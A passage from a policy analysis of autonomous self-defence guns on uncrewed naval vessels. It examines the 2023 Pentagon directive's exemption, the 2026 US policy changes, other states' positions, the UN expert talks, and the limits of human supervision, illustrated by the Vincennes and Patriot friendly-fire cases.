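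The omission matters a great deal when the attacker is a single boat. One boat that takes four minutes to arrive is not a saturation attack, and it is hard to describe as a time-critical one. A crewed destroyer with an automatic mode for shooting at single boats might therefore fall outside its exemption, while the uncrewed patrol vessel with the same gun would fall inside. The Pentagon has in effect given the wider exemption to the case where no sailor's life is at stake. The calculation of firing thresholds supported the opposite policy, since an owner with less to lose should need stronger evidence before shooting. One guess is that the drafters had seizures in mind, because a crew that comes to tow a drone away usually comes slowly and in one boat. Iran had taken the three Saildrones only five months earlier.

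Without the word "local", the exemption also sets no limit on distance. Destroying a radar that has locked onto a drone could arguably count as "defending" the drone, even if the radar is 100 kilometres away in another country. Rules of engagement would still determine whether anyone could fire, but the wording would not require senior review of such a weapon.

The restriction to materiel targets protects people less than it appears to, because a vehicle counts as materiel even with people on board. John Canning's proposal that machines should target only machines has the same gap. Scharre gives aircraft and vehicles, along with rockets and missiles, as examples of targets the exemption allows, and most aircraft and vehicles have people in them. An automatic gun that selects speedboats therefore seems to qualify for the exemption, even if a boat has six people on board, while one that selects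 swimmers climbing over the rail does not. The 2012 wording had the same gap, but its condition about time-critical or saturation attacks kept the gap small, because the weapons it covered were mostly there to stop missiles.

### What happened to the lost-communications rule

The Department of Defense left the rule on lost communications out of the 2023 version. Two other passages do some of its work.

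Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A gun that switched itself to automatic when the link failed would have such a mode, so it would have to qualify for exemption as an operator-supervised weapon instead. By definition, operators must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these passages imply that a gun nobody can stop once the link is down isn't operator-supervised and so needs senior review.

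That is the more natural reading, but an official who wanted to avoid the review could dispute it. The definition concerns how engineers design the weapon, and they designed this one with a link and a stop button. The glossary also defines failure as a loss of *intended* function, so the official could argue that if the engineers intended the gun to keep firing without a link, it has not failed when it does so.

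The 2012 rule ruled out such an argument for a weapon approved as semi-autonomous, and it was easy to test. Engineers could cut the link, present a target that no operator had selected, and see whether the gun held fire. Under the 2023 wording, somebody first has to decide what supervision means when the supervisor can't communicate with the weapon. The change matters most for vessels that are meant to keep operating when communications fail, such as the Navy's planned MASC craft.

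Applied to the patrol vessel, the two versions compare as follows. These are readings of the wording and not Pentagon rulings.

| Weapon on the patrol vessel | Senior review under the 2012 text? | Senior review under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires only at targets the operator has selected | No | No |
| Supervised automatic gun that fires at missiles and drones to protect the vessel | Yes | No |
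| Supervised automatic gun that fires at boats, crewed or not, to protect the vessel | Yes | Apparently not |
| Supervised automatic gun that fires at people coming aboard | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic gun that keeps selecting targets after the link fails | Yes | Probably |
| Supervised automatic gun that protects a crewed ship nearby from a missile | Yes | No |
| Automatic jammer aimed at a missile's seeker | No | No |

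### What an exempt weapon still has to pass

The exemption removes the senior review but leaves the directive's other requirements in place. To use it, officials would have to record that the patrol vessel's gun fell within an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. According to Scharre, the 2012 version did not require anyone to check during procurement whether a weapon was exempt, so a weapon that needed the review could have gone without it.

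The Navy would then have to test the gun in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and test it again after software changes. Lawyers would review whether it complied with the law of war and other applicable law. The Navy would have to certify that the gun's operators were trained. The controls would have to show clearly what the gun was about to do and how to switch it off. Commanders and operators would need to be able to exercise appropriate human judgement, and the gun would have to keep each engagement within the time and area they intended.

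At sea, the operator would follow the rules of engagement as before. The exemption also depends on how the weapon is used, so a commander who wanted to attack ships with the same automatic gun would need senior approval. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a navy can send an unmanned vessel somewhere it is bound to be challenged and then describe whatever follows as defence, as the Americans may have done with the Predator over Iraq.

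The exemption removes the second opinion that a review by senior officials would provide. The service that wants the gun also classifies it as exempt and arranges most of the testing, although a separate Pentagon test office oversees major programmes. Nearly all the checks in the senior review repeat duties that bind the services anyway. The exception is a requirement that the officials verify, before development, that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which for the patrol vessel would mostly be fishermen. The directive mentions non-targets nowhere else. Every weapon must keep unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but for an exempt weapon the service largely decides what is acceptable. A senior review would have given somebody outside the Navy a good opportunity to ask how many innocent boats the gun was likely to meet for each attacker.

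The 2023 version is stricter in other respects. The 2012 directive limited how long an autonomous weapon could take to complete an engagement, and the newer one adds a limit on area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon without bounds on time and place. A weapon that has passed senior review must go through it again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. But the 2012 directive required tests to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, while the 2023 one requires only "sufficient confidence", which Scharre considers a softer standard.

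The waiver for urgent military need does not remove the requirement for legal review. The 2012 version let the deputy secretary waive every part of the review except the legal check. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, requires legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

### Three reactions

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, read the new exemption as easing the use of autonomous weapons. He is right as far as approvals go. The effect will grow even if the wording stays the same, because each time the services replace a crewed ship or aircraft with an unmanned one, they add a platform that can carry an automatic weapon under the looser exemption.

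Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, described the aim differently in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He said the department wanted to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way. The spokesperson who answered DefenseScoop said the directive lets the department field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them.

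There is a reasonable case for this approach, since senior officials have little time and moving a Phalanx from a destroyer to an unmanned vessel doesn't make it worse at recognising missiles. The flow chart in the 2023 version also makes the process clearer by taking officials through the exemptions one question at a time. But the exemption was new, so "clarifying" is the wrong word for it. It also seems to cover automatic fire at boats, which experience with Phalanx against missiles does little to support.

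Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged the 2023 directive inadequate as a whole. It objects that the standard of "appropriate" human judgement lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is appropriate, and it wants a legal requirement of meaningful human control instead. Removing the exemption for unmanned vehicles or making the review more careful would not satisfy the organisation, because the Pentagon would still set the standard for its own weapons.

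### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's joint targeting publication explains how American forces choose what to strike in a campaign. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 on a revision approved two months earlier. The revision isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, so outsiders can't easily check Bloomberg's quotations against their context. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

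The passage describes AI initiating actions while people monitor them as a development from current practice, in which a person initiates the action. The same chapter suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation can't replace human thinking. Under the publication, commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war and rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

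The revision changes a different instrument from the one that authorises self-defence, although headlines about machines choosing targets obscure this. In targeting, staff officers usually select an objective in advance, study it and match a weapon to it. An operator defending the patrol vessel is reacting to a boat that nobody planned to meet, and does so under the standing rules of engagement. Self-defence does not appear in Bloomberg's account of the revision.

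The Pentagon's reply doesn't show whether the department intends to field an automatic gun on an unmanned vessel. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. But under the department's own definitions, Phalanx selects and engages targets in its automatic mode. The reply can be accurate only if "AI" excludes older software built on fixed rules, or if the critical decision is the one to turn the weapon on. On the second interpretation, a human would also be "in the loop" for an automatic gun on an unmanned vessel if someone had activated it that morning.

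### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the "Secretary of War" 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) The update is supposed to take account of rapid advances in AI and ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

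Trump's memorandum doesn't mention self-defence, unmanned vehicles or the senior review, and its general instructions could support quite different revisions. He wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and an official might consider the senior review one of them. He also wants AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. Having a supervisor with a stop button meets that definition. Having an engineer read the patrol vessel's log the next morning and adjust the software arguably does too, but the correction would come too late to help the people in the boat.

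In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American service members. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that friendly fire is a danger with automated defences. Gallego also warned that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

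Some senior officers are also cautious. In the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, says he can imagine AI determining what to hit, but that people would need to be confident it would use violence only where they intended.

No revised directive had been published or reported by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is unclear whether one exists. This is fairly weak evidence that the deadline was missed, because the Pentagon approved the April targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. Until a revision becomes public, the 2023 version remains the best public guide to how the directive treats self-defence.

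A revision could alter the exemption without changing its wording, by changing the definitions it relies on. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, from sensor to shot, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a review might have to cover a distant radar and the software that passes its tracks to the patrol vessel, as well as the gun. Tan wants officials to update the existing definitions but keep their basic structure. A small change to what counts as "operator-supervised" could settle whether the exemption still applies when a vehicle loses its link to the operator.

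The directive now has a yearly review, which CSIS describes as its first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 version already required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years, so the main change is that reviews are more frequent. The exemption could therefore change several times while a single ship is being developed. Congress might prefer more stable limits set by statute, which the department could not rewrite as it can its own directive. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports one attempt to legislate, and in October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put limits into the annual defence bill.

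### A new command and faster approvals

Two further announcements in autumn 2026 concerned organisation and procurement rather than the authority to fire. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes its purpose as building and providing autonomous systems for the rest of the military. The command was still only a proposal, despite that headline. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth asked in a memo for a pathway to the command by October 2027, and gave an existing office power to coordinate spending and develop a new way of buying weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,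 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November set earlier deadlines.

The work that National Law Review describes concerns money, organisation and procurement. It doesn't change who may open fire, but it could affect exempt weapons indirectly. The new buying process emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and the Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. An automatic weapon that skips senior review depends more on thorough testing, so rushed testing would remove some of the protection that the exemption leaves in place.

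The other announcement concerned weapons for shooting down drones. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* on a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals for them. It is probably the memo Hegseth signed on 28 September, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes in more detail. Officials should complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. They may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. They must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation.

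The department said that the memo doesn't modify the rules on using these weapons in operations, so it gives no operator or machine new authority to fire. The memo matters for unmanned vehicles because attack drones are among the threats they face, and a counter-drone gun is the sort of supervised, anti-materiel weapon that the 2023 exemption covers. Since such a gun is exempt from the senior review, the safety and legal reviews are much of the scrutiny it still gets. Moving a gun from an airbase to an unmanned ship looks like a new use that should have its own safety review, because the ship lacks the airbase's guards, who can switch the gun off. But an official under pressure to reuse earlier approvals might decide that nothing material had changed.

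### Permission and fielding

Before 2023, American policy already allowed machines to fire by themselves in defence of crewed ships. The 2023 exemption is the only change in these documents that bears directly on defending unmanned vehicles. It removed the need for an approval that officials had always been free to give, so it did not lift a ban on automatic defence. Some accounts nonetheless treat the documents as a single movement from human to machine decisions.

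Permission for automatic self-defence is not evidence that anyone has used it. For an American unmanned vessel to defend itself automatically, the Navy would have to want the function, pay for it, test it, put it to sea and issue orders that allowed an operator to switch it on. There is little public evidence of any of these steps, and the Navy's request for MASC designs included no means of self-defence. There is no public report of an American unmanned vehicle firing at anything in an automatic mode to protect itself.

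Secrecy makes this silence hard to interpret, and the exemption makes it harder. Officials from several parts of the Pentagon examine a weapon that goes to senior review, and Congress could question any of them about it. For an exempt weapon, the only record may be a note in a programme office's files saying that it didn't need the review. The public could therefore first learn of an automatic gun on an unmanned vessel when the gun engages a target.

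## How other states and the treaty talks treat defensive autonomy

The American exemption for defending unmanned vehicles has no obvious counterpart elsewhere. Britain, France, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine have taken public positions on autonomous weapons, but their definitions differ so much that the patrol vessel's automatic gun would count as autonomous in some of these countries and not in others. In September 2026 a group of experts from 128 states agreed on a working definition that covers the gun.

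### Six national positions

In its 2022 air doctrine, Britain's defence ministry softened its demanding 2017 definition, as Lundgren and Wood note, though the newer wording is still narrower than the American definition. The ministry also declared there that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and doesn't plan to develop any. That declaration doesn't cover the Phalanx guns on Royal Navy ships and wouldn't cover an unmanned patrol vessel.

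Britain's policy statement on military AI, also from 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. The phrase "suited to the context" does not specify when a person must act, so a commander who switches on an automatic gun might count as sufficiently involved. Since November 2024 a defence ministry rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, has set out how officials should manage the risks of AI projects and who is responsible for them. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might let AI select targets. The effect would depend on whether a person still had to approve each shot.

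France renounces only "fully" autonomous weapons. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee defined these as weapons that could change their own operating rules and act without any assessment by commanders. The committee accepted partly autonomous weapons if commanders set their limits. A gun with fixed criteria for firing would probably count as partly autonomous, whether it protected a frigate or an unmanned boat.

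China set an even more demanding test in a 2018 paper. To count as a lethal autonomous weapon, a system had to be lethal, run without human control from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few navies would want such a weapon, and an automatic gun with a stop button would not meet the definition. China later distinguished acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons, and many missile defence systems could count as acceptable.

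Israel uses several automatic defences, including Iron Dome and Trophy. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-generated transcript of talks on 1 September, records an Israeli delegate's argument that autonomy depends on who determines the target, not on exactly when the weapon acts on that choice. By this test, a missile that a soldier sends at a particular launcher is not autonomous, but Trophy is, because it picks each rocket itself. Israel also welcomed a proposal to limit the definition to systems that use lethal force. That wording would have made it easier to argue that the definition excludes a device for breaking up rockets.

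Russia and Ukraine both tie autonomy to unmanned equipment. In papers for earlier rounds of talks, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, other than a munition, that carries out missions without any operator involvement. That definition might exclude a Phalanx on a crewed ship but include the same gun on an unmanned vessel. The difference has little practical effect, because Russia attaches no restrictions to the definition. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new limits and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the UN's transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

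Ukraine's doctrine on unmanned systems, dated 1 January 2024, defines them as weapons or military equipment that can perform tasks autonomously, remotely or according to a pre-set plan. *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, written for Ukraine's forces by the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, quotes this definition and adds one for autonomous unmanned systems. These can detect, identify, select and engage targets on their own once somebody has activated them. But the guidelines also call for meaningful human control over the choice of target and the moment of engagement, and a checklist requires the operator to keep the final decision. A unit that followed this advice would therefore use its autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous ones.

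The guidelines make one allowance for defence. They advise Ukrainian forces not to use autonomous systems in densely populated areas unless military necessity is imperative, and give defence against attacks as an example. It isn't clear whether this means attacks on a city, a platoon or the unmanned system itself. If a system loses communications, it should go into a safe mode, which could mean returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. A patrol vessel that shut down would stop defending itself just when its operators could no longer defend it. These are recommendations, not evidence of what Ukrainian units do in combat.

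None of these six positions expressly addresses the defence of an unmanned vehicle. Ukraine's comes closest because it covers unmanned systems and mentions defence, but it does not connect the two.

### What the experts agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to write the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed.

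Missile defences were contentious from the start. In the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of December 2025 still mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

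In the end the experts did not exempt defensive weapons. Lundgren and Wood report that the agreed definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without an operator stepping in, if it can cause deaths by doing so. According to a UN transcript, shortly before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose of its design. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them.

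A Phalanx and the patrol vessel's gun can both kill people, so both seem to fall within the definition, even in a mode that fires only at missiles. Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad, because a system built purely to destroy equipment can kill somebody when debris lands on a town.

But the definition only determines which weapons the rules apply to. The December draft prohibited weapons that nobody could use lawfully and any use whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all other weapons and uses, it called for human judgement and control suited to the context. These general rules are mild enough that close-in defences, such as a ship's gun that fires at missiles a few kilometres away, can meet them fairly easily.

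The definition excludes a weapon when the people carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or group of targets themselves. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that those people had identified, and Norway's delegate gave that of a convoy of enemy tanks on a certain road. A category such as "fast attack craft" doesn't count as a specific group, because the machine then determines which objects belong to it. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction between a flotilla and a type of vessel.

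The experts also argued about how long before a strike a person may choose the target. According to the UN's transcript for 31 August, Ireland's delegate warned that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the more ground it covers. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator had also determined when and in what circumstances the weapon would strike. Israel objected to any test based on the moment of engagement. China pointed out that since the First World War some weapons have gone off only when something triggered them, so no operator could know the moment of engagement in advance. Singapore added that an operator can anticipate circumstances but can't determine them, because the weather and the enemy may change.

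Suppose the patrol vessel's operator selects the boat as a target when it is three nautical miles away, and the satellite link then fails. Two minutes later, the boat turns aside. If the gun still fires, it is acting on a human choice, so it isn't autonomous by Israel's test. Ireland's concern is that the choice no longer fits the facts. The right to fire in self-defence has also lapsed, but nobody can order the gun to stop because the link is down.

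Türkiye, which builds armed drones and unmanned boats, came closest to addressing unmanned self-defence. Its delegate stated for the record that Türkiye understands paragraph 36(d), one of the provisions on human control, as not ruling out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". On that reading, a commander could approve the patrol vessel's automatic gun before the vessel left port, and nobody would need to supervise each shot. No delegate replied before the chair suspended the meeting, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the group was hurrying to finish that night.

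### Why "defensive" makes a poor legal category

An exemption for defensive weapons would appeal to governments that own automatic missile defences, because it would keep those defences out of a treaty aimed at weapons that seek out and attack people.

The law of armed conflict gives these governments little help. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but lawyers generally accept this definition even outside it. A gunner defending a ship must therefore distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians, just as a gunner attacking one must. An attack can be unlawful even when the state carrying it out is acting in lawful self-defence under the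 UN Charter.

It would be odd for a treaty on autonomous weapons to relax these duties for defensive fire, because a fisherman mistaken for an attacker is in the same danger either way. Claims of defensive purpose are also easy to make and hard to check, since the same gun and software can protect a vessel one day and help it force its way into a harbour the next. Ireland opposed defining the weapons by what they are "designed to" do because this would create a loophole. A manufacturer could describe almost any armed vehicle as designed mainly for surveillance, with a gun for its own protection.

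Mobility weakens the category further. A gun guarding an airbase covers the same patch of ground every day, and the base commander can fence it off or warn people away. An unmanned vessel takes its defensive zone with it. If the gun covers a radius r and the vessel travels in a straight line at speed v for a time t, the total area it has covered is

πr² + 2rvt.

A stationary gun with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.8 square kilometres. On a vessel moving at 10 knots for a day, it covers about 445 square kilometres. Almost all of this area comes from the vessel's movement, which depends on where the owner sends it and for how long. That could be through a fishing ground, or into waters that another country claims and patrols. A coastguard launch that had stayed in the same place all morning could then end up inside the zone.

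By choosing an armed vessel's route, the sender helps decide whom it will encounter, even if each shot it fires is a defence against a real threat. An exemption based only on the moment of firing would not account for the choice of route.

### Limiting the target, the place and the time

Defenders of regulation reply that rules can limit what a weapon shoots at, where and for how long, even if they can't define its purpose. Engineers can build these limits into software, and testers can check them. The December draft asked states to restrict the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, and to confine weapons to a defined perimeter and military objects. It also asked for a way to deactivate weapons in time or have them disable themselves, and for safeguards to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human involvement. The draft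 said that states "should" take all these measures.

If the patrol vessel's operator had to renew the automatic mode every hour, each authorisation would cover about 19 square kilometres instead of 445, and the operator could look at the traffic ahead before renewing it. A limit on the number of engagements would stop a mistaken rule from sinking one boat after another. But under the hourly limit, a vessel that lost its link for more than an hour would also lose its automatic defence, even against missiles. A navy could reasonably set a longer period for missiles than for boats, since engaging missiles poses much less danger to bystanders.

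The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as a guardian of the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons' use, and for using them only where no civilians are present. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes stricter limits on targets. It would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, approach or touch, or whose target profile represents people. It would restrict the rest to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

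Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A machine trained to recognise the bus would not detect that its status had changed. A missile or a tank doesn't change status in this way, so a machine that targets one is less likely to hit something the law protects.

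Under these two rules, the patrol vessel's gun could fire automatically at missiles but not at people climbing aboard. It could in principle also fire automatically at a crewed enemy warship, so the ICRC's proposal would not limit autonomous weapons to unmanned targets. Explosive boats are harder to classify. Ukraine's Magura is a purpose-built weapon and so presumably military by nature, but a fishing skiff packed with explosives becomes a military objective only through its use. An operator would therefore have to decide whether to fire at the skiff, although the skiff could do as much damage as the Magura. Small drones raise a similar question, because soldiers often adapt commercial models.

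This puts the defender at a real disadvantage, but the rule is meant to do so, because a skiff carrying explosives can look the same on camera as one carrying fish. The earlier calculation of firing thresholds also supports the ICRC's position, because the patrol vessel has no sailors aboard to protect.

The ICRC has objections to autonomous anti-personnel weapons besides the risk of mistaken identity. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. A navy facing boarders in peacetime is in a situation closer to policing than to battle.

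All of these proposals deal mainly with armed conflict, but the navy most needs guidance for the patrol vessel's encounter with the boat, which happens during a tense peace. "Military objective" is a term from the law of war, so the navy can't use it to decide whom it may shoot in peacetime. A ban on developing certain weapons would still apply before a war, because it would restrict what the navy could build. Limits on use would help only if governments copied them into their peacetime orders.

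### What happened to the limits in 2026

The experts' report seems weaker than the drafts before it. The ICRC complained in August that the chair's latest draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature and contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC still urged states to accept the draft as a basis for negotiations, and praised its detailed measures for human control and its requirement that weapons be tested in realistic and varied conditions.

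Further cuts followed in the final week. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been lost. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the agreed elements require human control and judgement and specify how people must exercise them. He did not mention limits on targets, area or duration in his summary, so the December list of limits may not match what the group adopted. The elements are not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

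The next decision was up to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them members of the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) joined the coalition and Amnesty International in a statement calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

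The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that they will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had backed such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

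The Assembly decides by majority, but the parties to the weapons treaty decide by consensus. A binding protocol limiting automatic self-defence would therefore pass only if governments that own or want such weapons agreed, or at least did not object. Russia has rejected new restrictions, and Türkiye said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

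## What a human supervisor can do in the time available

American policy waives senior review for a gun that defends an unmanned vessel only if an operator can stop the gun in time. To stop a wrongful shot from the patrol vessel, the supervisor ashore has to notice that the gun has selected a target, identify it, decide that firing would be wrong, and get a command to the gun before it fires.

Any of these steps can fail. The supervisor may be looking at another screen, miss the fishing nets in a blurred picture, hesitate to overrule the computer, or press the button a second late. If each step succeeds nine times in ten and the failures are independent, all four succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the earlier peacetime example, for every real attacker, about ten innocent boats still set off the alarm after a warning. This supervisor would save six or seven of them, and the gun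 would fire on the rest.

If the gun instead needed approval for each shot, the same lapses would usually stop it from firing. It would fire on an innocent boat only if someone looked at the boat and approved the shot. Trained crews with far better equipment than the patrol vessel's have made that mistake.

### One supervisor, several vessels

The US Navy would like one control station to run several of its planned MASC vessels. Suppose that each vessel in a group raises an alarm about once an hour, at random, and that the supervisor needs three minutes to assess a boat. The boat takes about four minutes to reach the line at which the gun fires. If a second vessel raises an alarm within two minutes of the first, the supervisor will have less than three minutes left for the second boat. For n vessels, the chance of this is

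1 − e^(−(n − 1)/30).

| Vessels per supervisor | Chance that another vessel's alarm comes too soon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 47% |

The alarm rate and assessment time are invented, and the assumption that alarms arrive at random makes the supervisor's task look easier than it would be in an attack, when many would arrive together. If ten boats approached ten vessels at once, the supervisor could assess one boat properly and would have to guess about the others.

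Long quiet periods cause the opposite difficulty. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by having people look for rare, slightly larger jumps of a pointer on a dial. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. An alarm on a modern console can help a supervisor notice a boat, but it doesn't help someone who has seen nothing unusual for six hours work out what the boat is doing.

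### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A sailor reported a friend-or-foe code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's warnings on a military frequency couldn't reach the airliner, and its pilots didn't answer those on the civil distress frequency. As the aircraft came closer, crew members called out that it was descending and speeding up. Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and all 290 people aboard died.

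Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had been climbing throughout and had sent a civilian code. The military code had probably come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the sailor's equipment was still pointed there. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack the crew expected might have played a major part.

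The ship's design made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain didn't display altitude, so a sailor had to read successive figures from a small display and work out whether they were rising. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The patrol vessel's operator would have roughly as long. Keeping a person in the decision did not prevent the disaster, since Rogers had a trained team around him and had to authorise the missiles himself. But the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, who was not in the middle of a gun battle, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

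The recorded data were right, but whether a computer would have done better with them depends on the rule somebody had given it. It would have spared the airliner if the rule required an attacker to be descending, but would have shot it down sooner if the rule covered any unidentified aircraft that came from Bandar Abbas and ignored warnings.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a radar-homing missile. The unit sent a friend-or-foe query and received no reply. The Patriot's crew believed a missile was heading for their radar and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

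According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. The Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, and the unit lacked a full communications link to its headquarters, which might have known about the jet. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

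On 2 April Patriot units mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An officer had readied the launchers without meaning to fire, which removed the pause for review that keeping them on standby was meant to provide.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the friend-or-foe equipment, the poor sharing of information between units and the largely automatic operating method. That method suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

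### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The most recent fully investigated case involved a cruiser with a much newer version of Aegis. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that night, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles.

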